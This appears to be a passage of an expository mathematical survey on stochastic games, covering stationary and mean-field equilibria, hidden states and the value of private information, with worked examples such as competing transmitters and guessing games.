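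Qin and Etesami (2024), in *Learning ϵ-Nash Equilibrium Stationary Policies in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, stress that their analysis doesn't extend to games with dependent chains. In their example, households have solar panels and batteries. Each household's state is its stored energy, and it buys whatever else it needs at a price that depends on everyone's purchases. The chains are plausibly independent if the households live far apart. Neighbours under the same clouds run out of stored energy on the same days, so the product formula would understate how often they all have to buy at once.

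### The one-shot game

Not every list of shares is feasible. A player's measure must satisfy

$$\rho_i(s_i,a_i)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{s_i,a_i}\rho_i(s_i,a_i)=1,$$

$$\sum_{a_i}\rho_i(s_i',a_i)=\sum_{s_i,a_i}P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\,\rho_i(s_i,a_i)\quad\text{for every state } s_i'.$$

The last line requires the player to enter each state as often as it leaves it. The set of feasible measures is bounded and defined by finitely many linear conditions, so it is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners.

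For a transmitter, let $e$ be the share of periods with an empty buffer, $y$ the share in which it sends, and $w$ the share in which it waits with a full buffer. The buffer is empty next period if it is empty now and doesn't fill, or if the transmitter sends now, so $e=\tfrac12e+y$. This gives $e=2y$ and $w=1-3y$, so $y$ determines the whole measure. Since $w$ can't be negative, $y$ lies between 0 and 1/3.

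Once the other players' measures are fixed, $V_i$ is linear in player $i$'s own measure. It is the sum, over pairs of state and action, of the time that player $i$ spends there multiplied by the average payoff it gets there. For the transmitters, a lone send by player $i$ happens in a share $y_i(1-y_j)$ of periods and a collision in a share $y_iy_j$, so player $i$ earns

$$y_i(1-y_j)-3\,y_iy_j=y_i(1-4y_j).$$

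Etesami calls the result the virtual game. Each player picks one point in its polytope, once, and $V_i$ gives the payoffs. In 1965 J. B. Rosen proved that a one-shot game has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises if each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set, and its payoff is continuous in everyone's choices and concave in its own. The virtual game has such an equilibrium because each player's payoff is linear in its own choice, and therefore concave. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which requires each player's set of best replies to be nonempty and convex. This holds because the points that maximise a linear function over a polytope form a corner, an edge, a face or the whole polytope. The theorem also requires the map from the other players' choices to a player's best replies to have a closed graph, which follows from continuity.

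It matters that players choose shares of time and not probabilities. If a transmitter with a full buffer sends with probability $\sigma$, its share of sending periods is

$$y=\frac{\sigma}{1+2\sigma},$$

which bends as $\sigma$ grows. Against a rival that sends more than a quarter of the time, the payoff is a negative multiple of this curve, so it is convex in $\sigma$, and Rosen's theorem doesn't apply directly. Fink dealt with a similar problem by solving the Bellman equation state by state. Here a change of variables is enough.

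To turn an equilibrium measure back into a strategy, divide the time spent on each action by the time spent in the state:

$$\sigma_i(a_i\mid s_i)=\frac{\rho_i(s_i,a_i)}{m_i(s_i)},\qquad\text{where } m_i(s_i)=\sum_{b}\rho_i(s_i,b).$$

If the player spends no time in a state, the denominator is 0, and Altman and colleagues allow any mix of actions there. The choice doesn't affect the average because the chain leaves such a state for good.

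The virtual game is also much smaller than the original. Ten transmitters have $2^{10}=1024$ joint states, but ten numbers describe any profile of stationary strategies.

### Three equilibria for two transmitters

Player $i$ earns $y_i(1-4y_j)$. If the rival sends in less than a quarter of periods, each send has a positive average payoff, so player $i$ sends as often as possible, which gives $y_i=1/3$. If the rival sends in more than a quarter, player $i$ does best by never sending. If the rival sends in exactly a quarter, player $i$ earns 0 for any $y_i$.

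So if player 1 chooses anything other than 0 or 1/3, player 2 must be sending exactly a quarter of the time. Since 1/4 is itself neither 0 nor 1/3, player 1 must be sending exactly a quarter of the time as well. If both choose 0 or 1/3, they must choose differently, since the best reply to 0 is 1/3 and the best reply to 1/3 is 0. The equilibria are therefore:

| Shares $(y_1,y_2)$ | What a transmitter does with a full buffer | Payoffs |
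|---|---|---|
| (1/4, 1/4) | both send half the time | 0 and 0 |
| (1/3, 0) | player 1 always sends, player 2 never does | 1/3 and 0 |
| (0, 1/3) | player 1 never sends, player 2 always does | 0 and 1/3 |

In the first row, each transmitter's buffer is empty half the time, full and waiting a quarter of the time, and full and sending a quarter of the time. A transmitter with a full buffer therefore sends with probability (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. This is the only equilibrium that treats the players alike, and both would do as well if neither ever sent anything. The existence theorem shows that the game has equilibria, but it doesn't identify a good one.

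Singh and Hemachandra (2012), in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*, turn the search for all the stationary equilibria into a single minimisation problem. For the transmitters, it amounts to choosing $y_1$, $y_2$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ to minimise

$$u_1+u_2-y_1(1-4y_2)-y_2(1-4y_1),$$

where each $y_i$ lies between 0 and 1/3, and $u_i$ is at least 0 and at least $\tfrac13(1-4y_j)$. These bounds make $u_i$ at least as large as the payoff from player $i$'s best reply. The expression is therefore never below 0, and it equals 0 only when both players are already replying optimally. At (1/6, 1/6), for instance, each player earns 1/18 and could earn 1/9 by sending as often as possible, so the smallest possible value is 1/9.

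The product $y_1y_2$ makes the problem non-convex, and Singh and Hemachandra warn that general-purpose solvers may not find a global minimum. If the solver returns a positive value, we know it hasn't found an equilibrium. Other methods face the same difficulty, since Etesami shows that computing a stationary equilibrium is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary finite game, which is the case where each player has one state.

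### Limits that depend on other players

In the 2008 theorem, a player may face limits on long-run averages that depend on what the others do, and a deviation counts only if it respects the deviator's own limits. The proof computes each player's best reply with a linear program over that player's occupancy measures, then applies Kakutani's theorem. Altman and colleagues remark that one could also treat the problem as a one-shot game with constraints, and Etesami later took a similar approach.

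Altman and colleagues require every player to have a strategy that stays below all its limits by a fixed margin, whatever the others do. Without this slack, a player's best reply can jump. Suppose a regulator forbids collisions, so that $y_1y_2$ must be 0. If player 2 sends in any positive share of periods, player 1 must stay silent. If player 2 never sends, player 1 does best to send in a third of periods. Player 1's best reply therefore jumps from 0 to 1/3 when $y_2$ reaches 0, so the graph of best replies isn't closed.

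If the regulator instead allows collisions in 1% of periods, player 1 must keep $y_1$ below $0.01/y_2$, a limit that changes gradually with $y_2$. Never sending keeps the collision rate 0.01 below the cap. The game with the total ban still has the equilibria (1/3, 0) and (0, 1/3), but the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Players who remember

The virtual game compares a player's strategy only with other memoryless ones. In Fink's setting this loses nothing, because a player who sees the whole state and faces stationary rivals can't gain from memory. That argument doesn't apply here, because the player doesn't see the whole state.

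Suppose player 2's state is 0 or 1 and flips with probability 0.1 each period, and player 2 has no choices to make. Player 1 has only one state, guesses 0 or 1 each period, and earns 1 if the guess matches player 2's state. In the long run player 2 spends half its time in each state, so every memoryless strategy, randomised or not, earns 0.5 on average.

Player 1 can do better if it sees its payoffs. It repeats its guess after a win and switches after a loss. In both cases it guesses player 2's state from last period, which is still correct with probability 0.9, so it earns 0.9.

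Every memoryless strategy is thus a best reply among memoryless strategies, but player 1 can gain 0.4 by remembering a single payoff. If players can deviate to strategies with memory, this game therefore has no stationary equilibrium, nor a stationary ε-equilibrium for any ε below 0.4. The game satisfies Etesami's assumption about forgetting, since the gap between any two distributions of the hidden state shrinks by a fifth each period. If the state flips with a smaller probability $\delta$, the gain from memory is $0.5-\delta$, so it is larger when the state is more persistent.

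The papers differ in which deviations they allow:

| Source | What a player observes | What it may deviate to |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and colleagues | its own states and actions, but not its payoffs | any strategy based on those observations |
| Etesami | its own states, actions and payoffs | stationary strategies, by assumption |
| Qin and Etesami | its own states, actions and payoffs | "any policy", although players choose stationary ones |
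| *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* | its own states, actions and payoffs | stationary strategies, by definition |

Altman and colleagues hide the payoffs because a player could otherwise use them to estimate the others' states and actions. With payoffs hidden, players lose nothing by being restricted to memoryless strategies. A player learns nothing about the others from its own history, because the chains are independent. Memory doesn't enlarge the set of feasible measures either. Over any stretch of time, a player enters a state as often as it leaves it, give or take one, so the long-run shares under any strategy satisfy the same equations. The player therefore maximises a linear payoff over the same polytope with or without memory. If payoffs were hidden in the guessing game, player 1 could do no better than 0.5.

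Etesami justifies the restriction by the amount of computation that general strategies require, and adds in a footnote that a player in a Markov decision process can do as well with a stationary strategy as with any other. That is true if the player sees the state, but it can fail for a player who observes its payoffs and not its rivals' states, because the state of its decision problem is then partly hidden. Qin and Etesami use the looser phrase "any policy". If that included strategies with memory, the guessing game would have no stationary equilibrium, so their result makes sense only for stationary deviations, which are also the only ones compared in the virtual game. The later paper states explicitly that its equilibrium statements concern stationary policies.

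Payoffs can't be hidden from the players in these later papers, because the players don't know their payoff functions and have to learn from the payoffs they receive.

### When memory doesn't help

Memory doesn't help players, even those who see their payoffs, if every player's next state has the same distribution whatever its current state and action, because past payoffs then contain no information about current states. Ordinary repeated games, where each player has one state, are a special case.

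The transmitters' states do depend on their past, but all three of their equilibria still hold. A silent transmitter earns 0 whatever its rival does, so it learns about the rival only by sending. Sending empties its buffer, and it can't send again for at least two periods, by which time what it learned may no longer be useful.

The rival's buffer is full next period with probability 1/2, whether it is empty or full now. In the equilibrium (1/4, 1/4), the rival therefore sends with probability 1/4 two periods after the transmitter sends, regardless of what the transmitter learned, and another send is worth 0 on average.

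In the equilibrium (1/3, 0), player 1 sends whenever it can and cannot gain by deviating. Player 2 cannot gain either, even by sending when player 1's buffer is probably empty. If player 1 sends with probability $p$ in one period, it sends with probability $(1-p)/2$ in the next. These probabilities run 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and so on after a collision, and 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and so on after a successful send by player 2, approaching 1/3 in both cases. The probability is 0 only right after a collision, when player 2's own buffer is sure to be empty too. All the other probabilities are at least 1/4, so player 2's expected payoff from sending, $1-4p$, is never positive.

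The result changes if a silent transmitter can hear the channel. In the equilibrium (1/3, 0), player 2 can then hold its packet until player 1 sends. Player 1's buffer is certain to be empty in the next period, so player 2 sends safely and earns 1. By doing this every time, it earns 5/21, or about 0.24, per period instead of 0. The equilibrium (1/4, 1/4) fails in the same way, even though each buffer's state there is independent of its state in the previous period, which is the fastest mixing possible. The rival's last action still reveals its state, because a transmitter that has just sent has an empty buffer.

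## What happens when players are very patient and the state is hidden?

The trader in the first section had to weigh the benefit of using a secret against the risk of revealing it. In a longer game, the other side has more time to exploit what it learns. Researchers understand this trade-off best in games between two players with opposite interests.

The natural target for such games is the uniform value. A number $v$ is the uniform value if, for every ε > 0, each player has a single strategy that secures $v$ up to ε in every long enough game, whatever the opponent does, so the players don't need to know exactly how long the game will last. If the uniform value exists, the values of the $N$-round games converge to it as $N$ grows, and so do the discounted values (on the scale of a single round) as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

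In this section's main example, the state is 0 or 1, and in each round both players pick 0 or 1. Player 2 pays player 1 one dollar if both picks equal the state, and nothing otherwise. Only player 1 sees the state. Both players see the picks, but they settle the payments only at the end, so player 2 can't use them to work out the state.

If a fair coin decides the state each round, player 1 should pick the state. Player 2 matches it half the time, so the value is 1/2. If one toss fixes the state for the whole game, the same strategy does badly. Player 2 learns the state from player 1's first choice and picks the other number from then on, so player 1's payoff is zero in every later round.

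### A state that never changes

Let $\theta$ be the probability that the state is 1, and suppose that player 1 ignores the state. If both players pick 1, player 1 gets $\theta$ on average, and if both pick 0, player 1 gets $1-\theta$. By picking 1 with probability $1-\theta$, player 1 earns

$$u(\theta)=\theta(1-\theta)$$

whatever player 2 does, and no other way of ignoring the state guarantees more.

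Aumann and Maschler proved in the 1960s that the uniform value of a game with a fixed state is $\operatorname{cav}u(\theta)$, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. In the example, $u$ is already concave, so the value at $\theta=1/2$ is 1/4, and Player 1 gains nothing in the long run from having private information.

In other games, the best plan is to reveal part of the secret. Suppose that the state is X or Y with equal probability and that player 2 has three actions. Player 1's payoffs are:

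| State and player 1's action | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| X, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Y, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Y, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If player 1 ignores the state, player 2 chooses right and pays 0 on average. If player 1 reveals the state, player 2 chooses middle in X and left in Y, and again pays 0. Player 1 can do better by choosing top or bottom at random before the first round and playing it forever. Player 1 chooses top with probability 3/4 in state X and 1/4 in state Y. When player 2 sees top, the probability of X rises to 3/4. Player 2 then pays an average of 3 for left, 1 for middle, and $\tfrac34\cdot2-\tfrac14\cdot2=1$ for right. The same holds after bottom with the states reversed, so player 1 secures an average of 1.

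Here $u$ is 0 at a belief of 1/2 and 1 at beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4. The lottery moves player 2's belief to one of these two better points, and between them $\operatorname{cav}u$ is the straight line joining the values of $u$. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) notes that player 1 always has an optimal strategy that, like this one, reveals information in a single round and never uses it again.

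In the long run, player 1 can't do better than $\operatorname{cav}u(\theta)$, because player 2's belief can't keep changing. Today's belief is the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs, so the expected squared changes add up to at most 1/4, however long the game is. Over $N$ rounds, the average change is therefore at most $1/(2\sqrt N)$. If player 1's action depended noticeably on the state, the belief would change noticeably, so in most rounds player 1 nearly ignores the state and earns about $u$ at the current belief. These beliefs average out to $\theta$, so the average of $u$ over them is at most $\operatorname{cav}u(\theta)$. Player 1's advantage over $\operatorname{cav}u(\theta)$ in an $N$-round game shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

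### A state that moves by itself

Now suppose the state of the main example stays the same from one round to the next with probability $p$ and switches otherwise, where $p$ is at least 1/2. Renault proved in *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information* (2006) that the uniform value exists whenever the state follows a finite Markov chain that neither player influences.

In the main example with $p<1$, if player 1 ignores the state, player 2's belief drifts back to 1/2, and its distance from 1/2 is multiplied by $2p-1$ each round. At $p=2/3$, five rounds bring a belief of 1 down to 0.502. Player 1 can therefore play optimally for a long block of rounds, ignore the state for a few rounds, and start again. Player 2 can forget everything at the end of each block and start again. Each player can secure the limit of the $N$-round values this way, so the value exists and doesn't depend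 on the initial belief.

Player 1 can't use information about a fixed state without revealing something of lasting importance, but sometimes can when the state moves. Renault gives an example with three states, where the state either switches back and forth between $a$ and $b$ or stays at $c$ forever. Player 1 can freely use the knowledge that the state is $a$ and not $b$, because it soon goes out of date, but whether the state is $c$ matters for the whole game. The value is again a concavification, with $u$ replaced by the value of a game in which player 1 may use any information that fades and must not reveal any that lasts. The value would be the same if player 1 could see all future states in advance.

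Renault proved that player 2 has an optimal strategy and left the question open for player 1. Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, credit Abraham Neyman with proving that both players have optimal strategies, even if they observe past actions imperfectly.

These theorems don't say what the value is. Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues (2005), in *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information*, found it for the main example when $p$ is between 1/2 and 2/3:

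$$v_p=\frac{p}{4p-1}.$$

Player 1's optimal strategy depends on player 2's belief $\theta$ that the state is 1. When $\theta\ge 1/2$ (the other case is symmetric), player 1 picks 0 in state 0. In state 1, player 1 picks 1 with probability $(1-\theta)/\theta$ and otherwise picks 0 to hide the state. Player 2 then pays $1-\theta$ on average whichever number it picks. Player 1 can't earn more than this in a single round, since player 2 can pick 0 and pay at most $1-\theta$ on average.

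If player 1 picks 1, player 2 learns that the state was 1, and its next belief is $p$. If player 1 picks 0, the belief falls. At $p=2/3$, only two situations occur. In the round after a revealing pick, the more likely state has probability 2/3 and player 1 earns 1/3. With probability 1/3, player 1's pick in that round also reveals the state, and otherwise the belief moves to 1/2. At 1/2, player 1 picks the true state, which reveals it, and earns 1/2. Player 1 spends 3/5 of the rounds in the first situation and 2/5 in the second, so the average payoff is $\tfrac35\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac25\cdot\tfrac12=0.4$, which matches the formula.

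To derive the general formula, let $m$ be player 1's expected payoff in the current round, which equals the probability of the less likely state. By Bayes' rule, the expected payoff in the next round is $p-(4p-2)m$. The long-run average payoff must therefore satisfy $m=p-(4p-2)m$, which gives $m=p/(4p-1)$. This calculation assumes that a hiding pick always moves the belief to 1/2 or past it, which is true only up to $p=2/3$.

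Player 2's optimal strategy is simpler and depends only on player 1's last pick. Player 2 chooses the other number with probability $2p/(4p-1)$, which is 0.8 at $p=2/3$. If player 1 always picked the true state, player 2 would match it with probability 0.2 when the state stays the same and 0.8 when it switches. Player 1's average payoff would be $\tfrac23\cdot0.2+\tfrac13\cdot0.8=0.4$, no better than before.

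| Probability $p$ that the state stays the same | Value |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.429 |
| 2/3 | 0.4 |
| 0.759 | 0.348 |
| 1 | 0.25 |

Player 1's information is worth less when the state lasts longer, because revealing it lowers later payoffs more. After a pick that reveals the state, player 1 can earn at most $1-p$ in the next round. That is 0.5 if the state is redrawn each round ($p=1/2$), 0.33 at $p=2/3$ and 0.1 at $p=0.9$. Player 2's belief also takes longer to recover when $p$ is higher.

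Player 1's strategy is stationary in the current state and player 2's belief. Player 2's strategy is stationary in player 1's last pick, but not in player 2's own belief. At $p=2/3$, player 2 can hold the belief 1/2 after player 1 picks 0 or after player 1 picks 1, but it chooses 1 with probability 0.8 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1. Player 2 is indifferent between the two numbers in every round, so its belief doesn't determine what it does. Its probabilities are chosen so that player 1 can't gain by changing strategy.

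The problem becomes much harder when $p$ is above 2/3. Bressaud and Quas prove that the same strategy for player 1 remains optimal up to $p=0.719$ but not at a value just below 0.733. When $p$ is between 2/3 and 0.719, player 1's payoff is an infinite series, and player 2 must track all of player 1's picks since the last revealing one. The value 0.348 in the table is for an isolated $p$ at which Hörner and colleagues could still solve the game. When $p$ is close to 1 because rounds follow one another very quickly, *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* gives an algorithm for the limiting value.

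### When a player controls the state

Patient players may need memory even if both see the state and can influence it. In the Big Match, a classic game, player 2 picks 0 or 1 each round and player 1 guesses the pick. If player 1 guesses 0, the game continues, and player 1 gets 1 for that round if the guess was right. If player 1 guesses 1, the game freezes, and player 1 gets 1 in every later round if the guess was right and 0 if wrong.

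The uniform value is 1/2, but no stationary strategy guarantees player 1 more than 0. If player 1 guesses 1 with a fixed positive probability, player 2 can always pick 0, and the payoff eventually freezes at 0. If player 1 never guesses 1, player 2 can always pick 1. To do well, player 1 should guess 1 rarely, and a little more often when player 2 has picked 1 a lot. Jean-François Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that every finite zero-sum game with a visible state has a uniform value. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* stresses that players may need to remember past play to secure it.

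If one player also has private information, the uniform value may not exist. Suppose the state of the main example never changes, and the game freezes at the current payoff as soon as player 2 picks 1. The max-min is the most player 1 can guarantee with a strategy that player 2 knows, and the min-max is the least player 2 can hold player 1 to with a strategy that player 1 knows.

The max-min is 1/4. Player 2 can keep picking 0 until player 1's picks have revealed all they will about the state, and then choose whether and when to freeze the game. Player 1 therefore can't do better than ignore the state.

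The min-max is higher. Player 2 has to fix a rule for freezing the game. A good one is to draw a secret threshold and freeze the game at an unpredictable moment after player 1's share of 0s passes it. In state 1, player 1 wants the game to freeze while it is picking 1, so it starts with 1s and slowly raises its share of 0s. If the game freezes when that share is $t$, player 1 is picking 1 with probability $1-t$. In state 0, player 1 wants the game to go on while it picks 0, so it raises its share of 0s to the best level and stops there.

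Player 2 does best if the threshold exceeds $t$ with probability $1/(et)$ for $t$ between $1/e$ and 1, where $e\approx2.718$. Player 1 then gets $1-2/e\approx0.264$ in state 1 and $1/e\approx0.368$ in state 0, for an average of 0.316. The min-max is therefore 0.316, while the max-min is 0.25, so the game has no uniform value.

In *Stochastic Games with a Single Controller and Incomplete Information*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved that the value of such games exists if the informed player controls the transitions. If the uninformed player controls them, the max-min and the min-max both exist but may differ. Renault (2008), in *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller*, covers both the first result and his own earlier theorem. He assumes that player 1 can work out the state and everything player 2 observes, and that player 2's actions don't affect the next state or what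 player 2 observes about it. He treats player 2's belief as the state of a new game, then reduces that game to a single-player problem.

### When neither player sees the state

The two fishing fleets of the earlier sections play a hidden stochastic game. If future payoffs are discounted and the players' interests are opposite, both players have optimal strategies that are stationary in their shared belief about the state. Mertens had conjectured that in every finite zero-sum game, the discounted values converge as players become more patient. Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, disproved this with a hidden game that has only seven states.

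In some states, player 1 gets 1 per round and player 2 is in control. In the others, player 1 gets 0 and is in control. The players always know which kind of state they are in, but not the exact state. The player in control can continue or quit. Continuing produces one of two public signals, D or D′. Quitting either hands control to the other player or fixes the payoff forever at the one the quitter dislikes. Each consecutive D lowers the risk that quitting will fix the payoff.

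A run of $n$ Ds takes roughly $2^n$ rounds and leaves a risk of about $2^{-n}$. If $\lambda=1-\gamma$, a player who waits for such a run loses about $\lambda2^n+2^{-n}$. This loss is smallest, at $2\sqrt\lambda$, when $2^n=1/\sqrt\lambda$. Player 1 can wait for any number of Ds, but the game is designed so that player 2 only waits for an even number. If the ideal $n$ is even, both players lose $2\sqrt\lambda$ and the value is close to 1/2. If it is odd, player 2 has to wait for one D too many or too few and loses $2.5\sqrt\lambda$, so the value is close to $2.5/(2+2.5)=5/9$. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the ideal $n$ alternates between even and odd as it grows, so the value keeps oscillating between 1/2 and 5/9.

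Ziliotto builds similar examples in which players get no signals at all, and others in which one player sees the state and the other gets no signals. When both players get the same signals, such examples require a state that changes. Neyman and Sorin (1998), in *Equilibria in repeated games of incomplete information*, proved that every finite two-player game with the same signals for both players has a uniform equilibrium payoff if the hidden state never changes, even if the players' interests are not opposite. A payoff vector is a uniform equilibrium payoff if, for every ε > 0, one strategy profile is an ε-equilibrium in every long enough game and in every sufficiently patient discounted game, with payoffs within ε of that vector.

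Renault and Ziliotto (2018), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, show that the set of all equilibrium payoffs may have no limit as players become more patient, even when the state is visible. In one example, player 1 can take 1/2 per round at the start or let the game continue to a stage that pays player 1 for as long as both players agree and then pays player 2 forever. Since the payoffs never add up to more than 1, both players accept the second option only if it gives each of them exactly 1/2. That requires the discount factor $\gamma$ to satisfy $\gamma^N=1/2$ for some whole number $N$ of rounds. An equilibrium that pays both players 1/2 therefore exists at $\gamma=2^{-1/10}\approx0.933$ but not just above or below it. Player 1 can still take the sure 1/2 at every discount factor, which gives the example a natural prediction. The set of stationary equilibrium payoffs,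 however, always converges when the state is visible, as Renault and Ziliotto also prove.

When the state is hidden, knowing that players are very patient may not be enough to predict their equilibrium payoffs. Renault and Ziliotto construct a symmetric game with 13 states in which the players always know their current payoffs. For some discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, each player gets between 0.25 and 0.35 in every equilibrium. For others, also arbitrarily close to 1, each gets between 0.65 and 0.75. Equilibria that are stationary in the players' shared belief exist at every discount factor, but their payoffs fall in the same ranges and so don't converge as players become more patient. The game has no uniform equilibrium payoff. The same problem remains if the payoffs change by up to about 0.001.

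### Hidden states that players can't hold on to

In Ziliotto's game, one mistimed decision to quit can trap the players forever. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* rules out such permanent effects by assuming the Doeblin condition. For every ε > 0, there must be a number of rounds $m$ and a probability $\delta>0$ that work for every pair of strategies. Each pair must have a belief $\bar b$ such that, from every initial belief, the shared belief after $m$ rounds is within ε of $\bar b$ with probability at least $\delta$.

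Every zero-sum hidden game that meets this condition has a uniform value, which doesn't depend on the initial belief. The proof replaces the continuum of beliefs with a finite grid and adds a limited record of recent play. This gives an ordinary finite stochastic game, which has a uniform value by Mertens and Neyman's theorem. The beliefs in the two games can differ at the start, but under the condition they have repeated chances to come close, and from then on the games' payoffs are nearly the same.

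The fleets' game meets the condition if, whatever they catch, a high stock can become low and a low one high within a season, and the survey can give either result in both cases. When a game meets the condition, an algorithm can approximate its value to any accuracy, but no algorithm can decide for every such game whether the value exceeds a given number. The condition can't be weakened very far. There is a game with no uniform value that meets a weaker requirement, roughly that the effect of old actions on the belief fades along every sequence of actions and signals.

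### Several players who see the state

When interests are not opposite, it is not known whether every finite game with a visible state has a uniform equilibrium payoff. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* lists the main classes in which one is known to exist:

- all games with two players (Vieille, 2000);
- three-player absorbing games, in which at most one state can ever be left (Solan, 1999);
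- games with perfect information, in which at most one player has a choice in each state (Thuijsman and Raghavan, 1997).

If a mediator can send the players private signals during play, every finite game has an equilibrium payoff of this kind. In July 2026 it was still unknown whether this holds without a mediator for three or more players. The answer matters even for players who aren't extremely patient. The same paper proves that in a game with a uniform equilibrium payoff, small errors about how the players value the future matter little, because one strategy profile is an ε-equilibrium for all nearby ways of valuing it.

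In a stopping game, each player only chooses when to stop, and the first stop ends the game. Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, prove that every three-player stopping game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. For more than three players, they assume that the events everyone observes keep supplying fresh randomness, which the players can use as a public coin. Noise in the state played a similar role in restoring stationary equilibria in discounted games.

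## Do hidden states matter less when there are many players?

Adding players usually makes a stochastic game harder to solve, but it can also make hidden states matter less. In the guessing game with independent chains, a player could earn 0.4 more per round by remembering a single payoff. Now suppose there are many players, each with a state, 0 or 1, that flips with probability 0.1 each round. Each player guesses 0 or 1 and earns the share of the other players whose state matches the guess. A player who ignores the past earns 0.5 on average. A player who remembers can do better, because last round's payoff shows how many of the others were in each state, and on average 80% of any surplus over one half remains in the next round.

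| Number of other players | Gain per round from remembering |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.0032 |

With 10,000 other players, the share in state 1 typically differs from one half by only half a percentage point. A player loses almost nothing by treating the share as constant, and doesn't need to know anyone else's current state. Researchers call this the mean-field approach, after a method in physics that replaces the separate effects of many particles with their average effect.

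### An equilibrium against a fixed crowd

Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, study games in which each player has its own state $x$, and the other players matter only through $f$, the share of them in each state. A player gets $r(x,a,f)$, and its next state is $x'$ with probability $P(x'\mid x,a,f)$, so the crowd can affect transitions as well as payoffs. A strategy $\sigma(a\mid x)$ depends only on the player's own state. The pair $(\sigma,f)$ is an equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

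1. **Optimality.** The strategy $\sigma$ is optimal in the Markov decision process that a player would face if $f$ never changed.
2. **Consistency.** If everyone uses $\sigma$, the distribution reproduces itself:

$$f(x')=\sum_{x,a}f(x)\,\sigma(a\mid x)\,P(x'\mid x,a,f).$$

Adlakha and colleagues call this a stationary equilibrium. It is also called a mean-field equilibrium, which avoids confusion with the stationary equilibria of games with finitely many players. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) defines an approximate version, in which the strategy only has to be within ε of optimal against the crowd it generates.

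For example, suppose many transmitters share the channel from the earlier example, and a transmitter that sends earns $1-4y$, where $y$ is the share of the others that send. As before, everyone would send whenever possible if $y$ were below 1/4, and nobody would send if it were above. So if everyone uses the same strategy, $y$ must be exactly 1/4, and each transmitter with a full buffer sends half the time.

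With two transmitters, this equilibrium failed if a silent player could hear the channel. With many players, hearing the channel is worth much less. If a share $y$ of the others has just sent, about $(1-y)/3$ of them will send next, so sending is worth $\tfrac43(y-\tfrac14)$. This equals 1 when there is only one rival and it has just sent, as before. With 1,000 others, $y$ is rarely more than three percentage points above 1/4, so sending is rarely worth more than 0.04.

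To prove that an equilibrium exists, Adlakha and colleagues start from a distribution $f$, find the optimal strategies against it, and define $\Phi(f)$ as the set of all long-run distributions that these strategies produce. An equilibrium is a distribution $f$ that belongs to $\Phi(f)$. Much as in Fink's proof, Kakutani's theorem guarantees that one exists if payoffs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions and the crowd, and if players can randomise over finitely many actions.

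The possible distributions must also form a compact set. They always do when there are finitely many states, but they may not if a state such as a firm's product quality can grow without limit, because players may keep raising their states and the distribution may never settle. Adlakha and colleagues therefore assume that the benefit of a higher state fades as the state grows, and that in high enough states the actions that are best for the current round let the state fall on average. These assumptions keep every long-run distribution within fixed bounds.

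### When the equilibrium works for finitely many players

Real crowds are finite, so the mean-field strategy is at best approximately optimal in them. The approximation theorem of Adlakha and colleagues requires the equilibrium distribution to have a light tail. If the states are whole numbers, this means

$$\sum_x x^p f(x)<\infty,$$

where the exponent $p$ must be large enough for payoffs and transitions to vary continuously with the crowd when a difference at state $x$ counts with weight $x^p$. The theorem also assumes that a player's state moves by bounded steps and that payoffs grow no faster than some power of the state.

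Suppose the other players' starting states are drawn independently from $f$ and everyone uses $\sigma$. Then for any ε > 0, once there are enough players, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, whatever its own starting state. The proof uses the law of large numbers to show that the actual distribution of states approaches $f$ in every round as the number of players grows. One deviator hardly changes this distribution, and payoffs are continuous in it.

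This theorem lets the deviator see exactly how many of the others are in each state, so it also covers deviators with memory. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022) prove in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games* that a player who sees its own state and the crowd's distribution over states gains nothing from memory if the others all use the same stationary strategy. A player who sees less can't do better, even with memory.

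The theorem doesn't give the number of players needed, and it applies only to populations that start close to $f$. If all the transmitters start with full buffers, half of them send in the first round. Sending then loses 1 instead of breaking even, so a transmitter that knew this would wait.

Similar results hold for players who can't observe even their own state exactly. *Indefinite Linear-Quadratic Partially Observed Mean-Field Game* (2025) proves that strategies based on each player's own information form an ε-equilibrium in a class of games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

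### Dominant players and common shocks

A large number of players doesn't help if a few of them dominate. In one of Adlakha and colleagues' examples, firms invest to improve their products, which otherwise lose quality over time. If we number the quality levels $q=1,2,3,\dots$, a firm that invests $a$ earns

$$\frac{c\,q^{\theta}}{\text{average of }q^{\theta}\text{ over all firms}}-d\,a,$$

where $c$ and $d$ are constants and $\theta$ measures how much customers value quality.

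Suppose half the firms have quality 4, a quarter have 16, an eighth have 64, and so on. Among 1,024 firms, we would expect one with quality $4^{10}$, or about a million, roughly the combined quality of all the smaller firms. If $\theta=1$, this firm sells about as much as all of them together. Adding firms doesn't change this, because among a million firms we would expect one with quality $4^{20}$, again roughly equal to the combined quality of the rest. Every small firm's profit then depends on the largest firm's current state, so a small firm would pay to know it. The tail condition fails because the average of $q$ is infinite.

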